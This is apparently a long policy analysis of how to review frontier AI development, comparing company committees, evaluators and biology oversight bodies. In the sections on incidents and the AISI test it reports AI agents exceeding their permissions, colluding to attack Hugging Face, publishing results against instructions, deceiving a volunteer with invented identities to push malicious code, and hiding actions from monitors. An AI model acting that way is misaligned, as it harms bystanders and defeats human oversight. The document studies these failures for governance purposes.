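It makes sense to leave developers some discretion over what goes to review. They produce many versions of a model, and a committee that had to consider every small change would soon approve most of them without reading much. Under the Chinese rules, two committee members can approve minor changes, while listed projects go to outside experts. OpenAI could similarly specify which decisions its advisory group must see, starting with the first internal use of any model more capable than the last.

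OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that training should face a stricter requirement, under which developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful actions. A committee would then have specific documents to approve or refuse.

### Anthropic's policy

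Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the 2025 version, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model could go ahead. Executives therefore made the decision, as at OpenAI, but they informed both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which had power over the board's membership.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The new version relies on Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out planned safeguards, and Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models. Anthropic also dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors.

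Both companies have therefore made their requirements depend partly on what their rivals do. Anthropic can reasonably argue that if it stopped alone, a less careful company might take the lead. But a company in a close race can always make this argument, and that is also when it is most tempted to cut corners. A reviewer at either company could find a model unsafe by the company's own standards and still be overruled because of a competitor.

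### Who stopped GPT-6.1 Astra?

In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to the public. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quoted Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within the limits users set and on telling them what work it had done. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models, but Jain described a trade-off between reducing laziness and keeping a model within its limits. A model that gives up at the first obstacle isn't much use, but one that keeps trying may do things nobody authorized.

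This is good evidence that OpenAI will hold back a commercially valuable model, but weaker evidence that a committee can make it do so. It is unclear from the public explanation whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended against the release, executives decided before anyone asked the group, or the board's committee insisted.

OpenAI also had commercial reasons to wait. Customers don't want a model that exceeds its instructions and then describes its work badly, and the company was already under scrutiny for what its agents had done that summer. A harder test would be a model that customers wanted but the advisory group thought was dangerous to other people.

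In August, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release and kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. Its vice president of research and safety, Amelia Glaese, told reporters that researchers would be unable to proceed until the new requirements were met, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. In September, after a model in training got limited access to the internet, the company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, IT之家 reported.

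Most of these pauses followed something going wrong. The closest to prospective review was another pause in August, involving an earlier model called Astra. Preliminary tests could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, so OpenAI paused any work on it that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A threshold the company had set in advance seems to have affected its decisions before the model was released.

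OpenAI could show how much its committees influence major decisions by publishing a short record of each one. The record would include the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, whether the leadership agreed and whether the board's committee stepped in. Maryland requires IRBs to show their minutes with confidential material removed, so a company could probably publish similar records without revealing how its models work.

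### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord is one page long and voluntary, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary. It asks each company for four layers of protection:

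- controls that monitor models during training and use, and prevent them from getting into other people's computer systems;
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too; and
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

A company that ignored the accord would face embarrassment, and perhaps an angry president, but no penalty under it.

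The board committee is the more promising of the two independent layers, because directors can order executives to act and an auditor can't. OpenAI already had such a committee, so the accord may change more at companies without one. Much will depend on what "independent" means in practice, since a director who doesn't work at the company may still own enough shares to lose a lot of money if it delays a product.

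The accord establishes no common auditor or standard testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. A company can therefore choose its own auditor, which creates the same problem as choosing a commercial ethics board. The auditor also has a narrower task than an ethics committee. It checks whether the controls work as intended, and they could do so even for a model that the company shouldn't have trained.

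### OpenAI's embedded evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to go further by letting embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access to a company's internal models, records or staff, work inside their companies. Anthropic made its pledge in September 2026. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that OpenAI would do the same and give the evaluators "employee-like access".

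OpenAI had tried a version of this that summer. From July 21 to August 11, the AI safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher to examine its system for monitoring AI agents. The researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but OpenAI employees accompanied them and their OpenAI-issued devices couldn't leave the building. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its working safeguards, though the researchers hadn't verified this.

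OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. The exercise improved the monitoring, assuming the fixes worked, but readers of the summary had to trust that the omitted material would not change their conclusions.

On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations for a longer program. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* outlined their tasks, and the AI newsletter thezvi quoted the terms at length.

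| Evaluator | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with a list of approved staff to interview |
| METR | Look for behavior that OpenAI didn't intend in its largest reinforcement learning run | One training run at first, with a broader study of monitoring still to be agreed |
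| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests of model behavior | Six weeks, with no public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Study the internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's publication terms are better than those of the summer exercise. It will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but can't ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavorable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal, so readers would at least know where something was missing.

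Critics mostly objected to the limits on evaluators' access. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale said that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's Slack and only two seem able to talk to employees. She pointed out that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. That could discourage the employee with the most important thing to report.

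The lack of Slack access looks especially odd because OpenAI says in its account of internal deployment that employees can connect its models to Slack. The company presumably trusts its monitoring of the models, whereas an outside evaluator could later work for a competitor. Still, an outsider investigating how people responded to a warning would learn a lot from the messages they sent at the time.

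Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also called the program a retreat from Altman's promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for evaluators who investigated the July break-in. He said that the evaluators needed the same access as an employee, but that OpenAI had instead hired them to do a specific job. Another, Mikita Balesni, recalled seeing auditors negotiate for small improvements in access that he thought Altman had already promised them. The three may resent OpenAI, but they had direct experience of how it dealt with evaluators.

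Mother Jones complained in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI often gets to approve both the members of the evaluators' teams and the staff they interview. The magazine's parent organization is suing OpenAI, but OpenAI's own announcement supports part of the criticism. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's first assessment would be narrower than the one METR proposed in October. METR had said evaluators would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

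OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also told Boise State Public Radio that evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. Starting with limited pilots is reasonable, since neither side has much experience with this. But Altman did not mention a limited pilot when he made his promise, and the company could have avoided much of the criticism by giving a date for fuller access.

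The more basic gap is in the evaluators' four tasks, which all concern how models behave or how well OpenAI can detect bad behavior. As thezvi pointed out, none is to check whether the company follows its own safety procedures. An evaluator with that task could ask to see the last ten decisions to move a model into internal use and count how many went to the Safety Advisory Group. The announced terms don't let evaluators stop a training run or a launch, so their influence will depend on what they can publish and whether OpenAI's directors read it.

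California sued OpenAI the same month. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the July break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control, and that OpenAI's internal culture put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. The state has yet to prove these claims, and the number of incidents may depend heavily on what it counts as one. If the case goes ahead, the court could order OpenAI to hand over internal messages that its embedded evaluators aren't allowed to read.

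## What do national review bodies for risky biology show?

OpenAI's outside evaluators see only what the company allows, and none of them can stop a training run. A government can give reviewers stronger powers, and the US and Britain have reviewed some kinds of risky biology at national level for decades. Their experience is relevant to AI because their reviewers often have to consider bystanders as well as research subjects.

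| | Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (US) | National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (US) | Enhanced-pathogen review under the 2017 policy (US) | Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (Britain) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Advised a funder that could withhold money | Advice only | Recommended; the funding agency decided | Grants or refuses licenses; unlicensed work is a crime |
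| Trigger | New kinds of gene-splicing experiment, later mainly gene therapy | A request from the government | Funded work likely to make a potential pandemic pathogen more dangerous | Creating, keeping or using human embryos outside the body |
| Members | Scientists and other experts, with some lay members | Mostly scientists and security experts from outside government | Federal officials | Ministers' appointees, mostly from outside medicine and embryo research |
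| Openness | Public meetings | Often public, but closed for its best-known case | Private | Publishes minutes and inspection reports |
| Cases | Hundreds | Few | A handful | More than 100 clinics and a much smaller number of research projects |

### From a national committee to local ones

In the early 1970s scientists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared it could create new diseases, and in 1974 they called for a voluntary pause on certain experiments. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, set up the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee and in 1976 issued safety guidelines.

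The committee met in public and at first reviewed many experiments individually. As researchers gained experience and the feared accidents did not happen, NIH relaxed the guidelines and left most decisions to biosafety committees at universities and other institutions. The precautions might partly explain the good safety record, so NIH was sensible to relax them in stages.

*Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* (Jordan, 2019) describes the levels of review that resulted. Making a microbe resistant to a drug that doctors need to control it requires approval from both the local committee and the NIH director. Breeding genetically altered mice that need only basic containment requires notifying the local committee when the work starts, while buying such mice requires no review. In September 2019 there were 1,362 registered biosafety committees, each with at least two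 members from outside the institution.

The national committee kept a role in unusual cases, especially gene therapy trials. Its 15 members held public hearings on projects that NIH or a local committee thought needed more scrutiny. In 2019, NIH ended this role, renamed the committee, and gave it the broader job of discussing new technologies. NIH is still adjusting the local system. In August 2026, its *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed extending the guidelines to all biological hazards while removing some requirements for low-risk research.

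The guidelines were a condition of NIH funding, so companies that used their own money could legally ignore them, though many followed them voluntarily. In 1977 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed an ordinance that applied them to all recombinant DNA research in the city, whoever funded it.

### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two teams with NIH funding, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the US, altered H5N1 bird flu so it could spread through the air between ferrets. Ferrets catch flu much as people do, and H5N1 had killed more than half the people known to have caught it. The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity whether journals should publish the results.

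In December 2011 the board recommended leaving out the details needed to repeat the experiments. After reading revised versions the following March, it supported full publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. *Nature* and *Science* then published the papers.

The board's advice had some influence, since the journals waited for months, but they could have published without its agreement. The Dutch government had more legal power over Fouchier's paper because it required him to get an export license. The board also gave its advice after the scientists had made the viruses, so it could discuss who should learn the method but not whether the experiments should take place. Conference reviewers of AI papers have the same problem because they see the research after it has been done.

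### US review of enhanced pathogens

The government paused funding for some experiments of this kind in 2014. In 2017 it ended the pause and introduced advance review by a group of federal officials, who reviewed only a handful of projects. Few scientists do such work, so the low number isn't necessarily a bad sign. But the funding agencies chose which projects to refer, and the government did not publish the reviewers' names, so outsiders could not tell whether the agencies had missed any that needed review.

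A stricter policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*). The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy. They missed the deadline, and Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay. The government released the replacement on July 28, 2026 (NIH, *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 2026), almost 11 months late.

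The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. The ban covers research that could have serious consequences for society and that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily or infect new species. Research that only has the potential for such an outcome can still get funding after review.

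Suppose a virologist wants to study how a bird virus adapts when she grows it in human cells. The virus might become able to infect people, so she would have to declare that risk in writing. A committee of at least five experts at her university would help her analyze the risks and benefits. If an agency wanted to fund the study, a single national review body would examine her safety plan and try to make a recommendation within 90 days. If the virus unexpectedly became more dangerous during the study, she would have to stop and tell the agency within 24 hours. Breaking the rules could cost her university its federal life-sciences funding for up to five years.

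The policy improves on the 2017 system in two ways. The national body must name its members and report on its recommendations every year, leaving out sensitive details. It can also check up to a quarter of scientists' declarations that their work does not need review. The EU's ethics experts found that applicants missed many issues in their own projects, so these checks could matter more than the reviews.

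The agencies had 90 days to set up the body, but it is unclear whether they have done so. An earlier suspension of funding for potentially dangerous studies remains in force until they finish the new system. Delay therefore stops the research, whereas under the EU AI Act a product test can normally go ahead if an authority doesn't respond.

Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomed the policy's ban and noted that it would cover experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. A critic in Infection Control Today (2026) asked what gap another committee would fill and who would choose its members.

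The policy still mainly binds people who receive federal money. A university that takes such money must also report dangerous work it funds from other sources, but a laboratory with no federal funding is only "strongly encouraged" to set up similar oversight. The U.S. Government acknowledges that stopping dangerous work that the policy doesn't cover would require a new law. Designing a dangerous virus on a computer is also allowed, unless the work involves a foreign country, institution or person on a list of concern. The rules apply once someone seeks funding to make the virus. Officials will monitor AI in biology but did not ban its use in hazardous projects, as Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) pointed out.

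Senator Rand Paul, a Republican, has proposed an independent board whose decisions would bind federal agencies, according to LegisTrack's *Risky Research Review Act*. A Senate committee approved his bill by 11 votes to 2 in July 2025. The committee had also approved the bill in the previous Congress, but the full Senate never voted on it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Rand Paul pandemic research bill breezes through Senate homeland security committee* (2025). The proposed board would be stronger than the new review body, but it too would decide only what the government may fund.

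### Britain's embryo licenses

Britain regulates work with human embryos whether a university, a charity or a company pays for it. Under a 1990 law, anyone who creates, keeps or uses a human embryo outside the body needs a license from the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority. Working without a license is a crime, and inspectors can enter a laboratory and examine its records.

Parliament itself banned keeping a human embryo in the laboratory for more than 14 days, and the authority cannot license an exception. For research within that limit, the authority must be satisfied that the project serves one of the purposes listed in the law and needs to use human embryos. This lets elected politicians settle the most controversial question while specialists consider individual projects.

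In February 2016 the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority allowed Kathy Niakan's team at the Francis Crick Institute in London to edit genes in human embryos. The team could not implant the embryos and needed approval from a research ethics committee. The application took more than four months. Strict licensing therefore did not prevent this controversial research, and the scientists had a clear legal basis for it.

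However, the law depends on a definition that can become outdated. Scientists can now use stem cells to grow structures that resemble early embryos. These may raise some of the same ethical questions, but they don't clearly count as embryos under the law.

### Jordan's committees for AI

Jordan, then a professor of public administration at Virginia Tech, thought that biosafety committees were the best model for AI. Each institution would have a committee of at least seven people, including AI experts and at least one person from outside the institution. It would refer the riskiest projects to a federal committee. She also suggested that, as AI systems became more capable, one member speak for them, much as veterinarians look after the interests of laboratory animals.

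Biologists sort microbes into four risk groups, and Jordan proposed four for AI:

- **Group 1** poses no threat to people's welfare or their ability to make decisions. Her example is software that adjusts a game to the player.
- **Group 2** could do limited harm that timely precautions can prevent, as when doctors lose diagnostic skill because they rely on a program.
- **Group 3** could do significant harm, as with a system designed to form emotional bonds with people.
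- **Group 4** could do irreparable harm that nobody yet knows how to counter, as with a superintelligent system that copies itself beyond human control.

Researchers would notify the local committee about many projects in group 1 and need its approval for those in group 2. Projects in groups 3 and 4 would generally also go to the federal committee. Penda's tool for clinicians would probably belong in group 2, while a companion chatbot that lonely users depended on might reach group 3. Jordan's scheme would therefore give the chatbot more scrutiny than OpenAI's framework does, because she treats emotional dependence as a danger in itself.

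The risk groups work less well for general-purpose models. The smallpox virus belongs in the same group whoever handles it, but the same AI model can correct a student's spelling, advise a doctor and act as someone's companion. The committee could place the model in the highest group that any of its uses might fall into, which would send most frontier models to the federal committee. It could instead classify each use separately, but the developer may not know the uses in advance.

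Jordan's system would also need legal force. She wanted institutions to give the government a formal assurance that they would follow the rules, as they do for research on human subjects. Universities give such assurances because they want federal grants, which a large AI company can do without. Jordan recognized that Congress would have to authorize the federal committee, and she warned that a board without a powerful agency behind it could be too weak to enforce its decisions.

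### Proposals for a national license or board

A license would deal with this problem. In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate committee that the US should create an agency to license the most capable models. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent body to license companies developing sophisticated general-purpose AI. Congress enacted neither proposal. The US still has no federal law specifically for these models, and the Trump administration opposes binding rules, according to NDTV's *Experts Urge "Immediate Changes" To Prevent Rogue AI*.

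More recent proposals from the industry have been milder. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that in July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, suggested a standards body to develop ways to measure AI risks. Such a body could help a licensing authority decide what to test for. Without a licensing authority, companies would decide what to do about a bad result, as they do under the White House Accord.

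### Proposals for an international body

A national license would not bind a developer in another country. In 2024, a group of scientists proposed that national authorities handle domestic AI incidents and that an international body eventually make sure countries take basic precautions. These precautions would include registering models and setting "tripwires", warning signs that would require action, according to Fortune (2024).

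*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) goes much further. It proposes halting dangerous advances in AI capabilities until development can proceed safely, while leaving people free to use current safe applications. This is more like the 14-day limit on embryo research than the committees that decide individual cases.

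On October 13, 2026, after AI models from several companies had broken into other organizations' systems, about 400 scientists published *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026). An early copy had 420 signatures, including those of the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and the total was close to 500 by October 24, according to Infobae's *Más de 400 científicos acusaron a los laboratorios de IA de negligencia* (2026). The scientists recommended three things:

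- Developers should immediately adopt strong containment for models capable of cyberattacks and, at first, keep them disconnected from the internet.
- An international body should set standards for giving models more outside access safely, and keep a record of containment failures.
- Organizations must report security incidents that involve such failures to the body, which would eventually make them public.

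The international body proposed in the scientists' letter would be closer to a standards organization with an accident register than to a regulator, although *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (Nichols, 2026) presented the letter as a call for a regulator. The letter did not propose letting the body refuse a training run or punish a company. That makes the body easier for governments to accept, but someone else would have to enforce the standards and the duty to report.

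Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the letter. He has argued that the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. This is a weak reason to reject the letter's recommendations, since better containment and shared accident reports are standard remedies for engineering failures. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, made a different objection a few days earlier, telling Reuters that the AI Act was enough to deal with rogue systems.

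In September 2026, 20 countries asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, help verify compliance and bring governments together when AI reached certain capabilities (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). On the same day, Trump told the UN that the US rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Most of the leading AI companies are American, so a body that the US refused to join would have little power over them.

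Canada has proposed a "technology stability board" that would evaluate AI models before release, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. The proposal is based on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system and makes recommendations. Canada's AI minister called the board urgent on December 3 but would not confirm that it would go ahead, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026).

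### Investigating after an incident

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI have proposed a US agency that would investigate serious AI incidents after they happen. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* quotes their argument. They base the proposal on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. The board can demand evidence and interview employees, and airlines must preserve the wreckage and records.

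By contrast, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, outsiders apparently examined the incident only with OpenAI's consent. An agency with legal powers could demand the agents' logs and ask employees what they knew beforehand, without the company's approval of whom it interviewed. Arnold and Llerena would limit such an agency to incidents that met clear criteria and would protect some confidential information.

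Investigating an incident doesn't delay ordinary work, and investigators can rely on evidence of what happened rather than predictions. Their findings could also improve advance review. If five incidents began with the same mistake in setting up a test environment, a committee would know to look for it in later plans.

An agency of this kind can investigate only after someone has been harmed or nearly harmed. Air travel became safer partly because each crash left other planes and passengers to benefit from what investigators learned. Such an agency would be a poor main defense against an AI system that might help someone start a pandemic. The transportation board also can't order airlines to follow its recommendations. It relies on a separate regulator to do that, and the US has no equivalent regulator for frontier AI.

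### Which model fits AI?

The US bodies get their power mostly from federal funding, so private money is the biggest obstacle to copying them. Britain's embryo license avoids this problem because it covers the activity no matter who funds it. A US license for frontier AI would need a new law, but so would any other scheme that forced private developers to submit to review.

A license needs a clear trigger, though, and AI has nothing as easy to recognize as a human embryo. The U.S. Government used to have another simple trigger for biology, a list of dangerous microbes, but has replaced it with a judgment about risk. Reviewers will have to decide what counts as a "substantial risk" or a serious consequence for society, and they could easily disagree. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) therefore recommends objective, published criteria. AI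 reviewers would face a similar problem even if the law used computing power or tested capabilities as a first filter.

The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee copes best with this uncertainty. It could start without a perfect list because it could examine unfamiliar experiments one at a time and relax the rules for those that proved safe. An AI committee could do the same with, for example, the first models that run for weeks without supervision. But while a bacterium that was safe to alter last year is probably still safe, the AI committee's experience might go out of date faster because a test environment that contained earlier models may not contain new ones.

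Physical containment is harder to adapt to AI. A virus can leak from a laboratory, but it doesn't look for a way out, as AI agents have done in their test environments, sometimes successfully. Someone who steals a model can also copy it in a way that isn't possible with a freezer of samples. Inspectors could still visit data centers and check how a company separates its models from the internet. The embryo authority's power to enter laboratories and examine records would transfer well, as would the crash investigators' power to demand evidence.

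AI companies would probably object to public hearings because rivals could learn their plans and attackers could learn what a model can do. Gene therapy companies had trade secrets too, and the committee still discussed their trials in public. For a dangerous capability, reviewers could follow the new US biology policy and publish their recommendations without the sensitive details. Reviewing a few cases in secret, as happened under the 2017 policy, would give the public little reason to trust the result.

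Speed is a problem for any national body. If a developer released four models a year and each waited 90 days for approval, one after another, the developer would have a model awaiting approval for 360 days a year. The number of cases is more manageable, because only a few companies train frontier models. A national board could probably keep up with their largest training runs, but not with thousands of product experiments.

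The national board could leave smaller decisions to committees inside the companies, as NIH left most gene-splicing experiments to local committees. Those committees would need members from outside the company. The board could also check a sample of the projects that companies decided not to send it, as the new US biology reviewers can.

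## Can review before the work starts catch capabilities nobody predicted?

A national board that approved a frontier training run would be approving a model that did not exist yet. A virologist who wants to alter a bird virus can at least tell the board which virus she will start with. An AI developer can describe its data, computing power and precautions, but it has to guess what the finished model will be able to do. This suggests an argument against relying on prospective review:

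1. A committee that reviews work in advance judges a written plan.
2. Nobody fully knows what a model can do, or will try to do, until people have trained it and used it.
3. The plan may therefore describe the model wrongly, and the committee may approve something quite different from what happens.

### Can a committee look beyond the plan?

The first premise is true of many ethics committees, including the university committees that never return to a project after approving it. But a committee doesn't have to believe a plan's predictions. Suppose a developer wants to test a model with an open internet connection and predicts that the model won't be able to break into other people's computers. The committee can't check this before the model exists, but it can refuse the connection, and then it matters less whether the developer is right.

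OpenAI adopted a similar precaution after its agents attacked Hugging Face. It now thinks frontier models can be trained responsibly only without live internet access, and it has its strongest models try to escape so that it can find weak points first.

This leaves the committee less to guess, but it still has to judge whether the barriers will hold. In September 2026, a setup error let an OpenAI model reach the live internet during training, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

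### What smaller models can predict

The second premise is too strong if it means that developers know nothing in advance. Before OpenAI finished training GPT-4, it predicted how well the model would predict text, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. It also forecast GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. OpenAI reported in 2023 that both forecasts were close. But it also reported a test on which larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

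Some apparent surprises come from measuring the wrong thing. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will finish the task in about 11% of its attempts. If a larger model gets each step right 95% of the time, it will finish in about 60%. Someone who counted only finished tasks would see a sudden jump, even though accuracy on each step had improved steadily. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many reported jumps in ability were of this kind.

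This helps only if someone has thought of the right skill to measure. It also concerns what a model can do, but a reviewer needs to know what the model will do when a task is difficult and nobody is watching. Small-scale trials can give some evidence about this behavior too. OpenAI studied models' behavior in smaller runs while its largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold in August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

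### The AI Security Institute's cyber test

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, ran a routine evaluation of seven models' hacking skills. Each agent had to solve a security challenge on a simulated network. AISI gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the most the models could do. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organizations, in 10 of the 122 runs.

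| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and used invented identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting it. The code was refused. The agent also sent messages and files to other people. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone, and none of these people had agreed to be part of a security test. Unlike the researchers who once sent flawed code to the maintainers of Linux, the people running this test did not know that they were experimenting on people.

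AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it. AISI could not yet tell to what extent the agents believed they were in a fictional test.

A careful committee could have caught part of this in advance. The plan showed the open connection and the missing filters. A reviewer thinking about bystanders would have asked whom an agent might contact, but might not have guessed that it would invent colleagues.

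The institute had considered the risk of internet access with earlier models and found it acceptable. It admitted that "we did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". This is probably the most realistic way for an approval to go wrong. The institute's description of the risk may have been accurate at first and become false as the models improved, even though nobody changed the plan.

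The tests also departed from the plan. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge seem impossible to solve by permitted means. The mistake doesn't fully explain the agents' behavior, because they sometimes behaved the same way with correct instructions. But a committee would have approved a solvable task, and it could have found the mistake only by checking the tests themselves.

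### OpenAI's July incidents

OpenAI had found a similar gap in its own testing. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes a model designed to work by itself for very long periods. When OpenAI gave some employees monitored access, the model did things that the company's existing tests had not revealed. In one case, OpenAI told the model to post its results only on the company's internal messaging system, but it followed conflicting instructions that came with the task and published them on a public website.

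Earlier models had given up when they met the company's restrictions, but this one kept trying, so tests designed for the earlier models gave OpenAI little warning. OpenAI concluded that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior". It paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, and added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions, because each step can look harmless by itself. It then restored limited access. OpenAI quickly withdrew the public results, but other people had already used them in their own work.

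The attack on Hugging Face that month was much more serious. METR, which investigated it, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and that about 700 had joined the attack. If a committee had approved this as a test of isolated agents, it would have relied on a false description.

Months before the attack, two employees warned executives that OpenAI was not adequately monitoring its newest models during testing, according to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation. The employees said that executives told them the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible and added no precautions. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company takes such concerns seriously. The employees had not predicted this attack, but a committee could have acted on their warning without knowing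 what the agents would do.

### What would 122 clean runs prove?

Suppose instead that all 122 of AISI's runs had gone as intended, and that a committee took this as evidence that more runs would be safe. If each run has a probability *p* of going wrong, and the runs are independent, the chance that *n* runs all go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The committee can find the highest plausible value of *p* by setting that chance at 5%:

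(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 122 clean runs, the 95% upper bound is 3/122, or about 2.5%. If the true rate were higher, a clean record this long would happen less than about 5% of the time.

At a rate of 2.5%, 10,000 further runs would produce about 250 unsanctioned events. The true rate might be far lower, or even zero, but 122 clean runs are too few to show that. The committee would need about 30,000 clean runs to bring the upper bound down to one in 10,000.

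Even this modest reassurance applies only while the model and the conditions stay the same. The five other models in AISI's test had 44 clean runs between them. Treating them as one group gives an upper bound of about 7% on their rate of unsanctioned actions. Mythos 5 took such actions in 21% of its runs on the same kind of challenge. A committee that had approved Mythos 5 based on the other models' results would have been badly misled.

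Earlier runs also affected later ones. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others, and later agents found and used what it had left behind. A fault that spreads this way can affect several runs.

A record can also look clean because nobody noticed the failures. AISI discovered its incident through general security monitoring and is now checking past evaluations for similar behavior it may have missed. A model might also behave better because it recognizes a test. OpenAI has suggested that developers track how often this happens and set limits that would block further work, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

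### Monitoring boards and stopping rules

Medical researchers accept that a protocol can't reveal every danger, so they look for harm while a trial is under way. In the 1980s, a large US trial tested drugs for irregular heartbeats in heart attack survivors. Many doctors expected the drugs to save lives. An independent monitoring board examined the results as they came in, and in 1989 the researchers stopped using two of the drugs because too many patients assigned to them were dying. By the final count, 63 of the 755 patients assigned to those drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 assigned to placebos.

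A monitoring board usually agrees in advance on the results that would lead it to recommend stopping a trial. It demands especially strong evidence at early checks, because repeated checks make the board more likely to see an alarming difference that is due to chance. The later Penda trial in Nairobi had such a board.

An AI board could set a simpler rule for rare, serious events, such as ending every run of a test after one confirmed attempt to deceive an outsider. AISI stopped its evaluation within an hour of the first alert, but the behavior had begun three days earlier. Since a board can't meet within minutes, the system would have to pause automatically, and the board would then decide whether to restart it.

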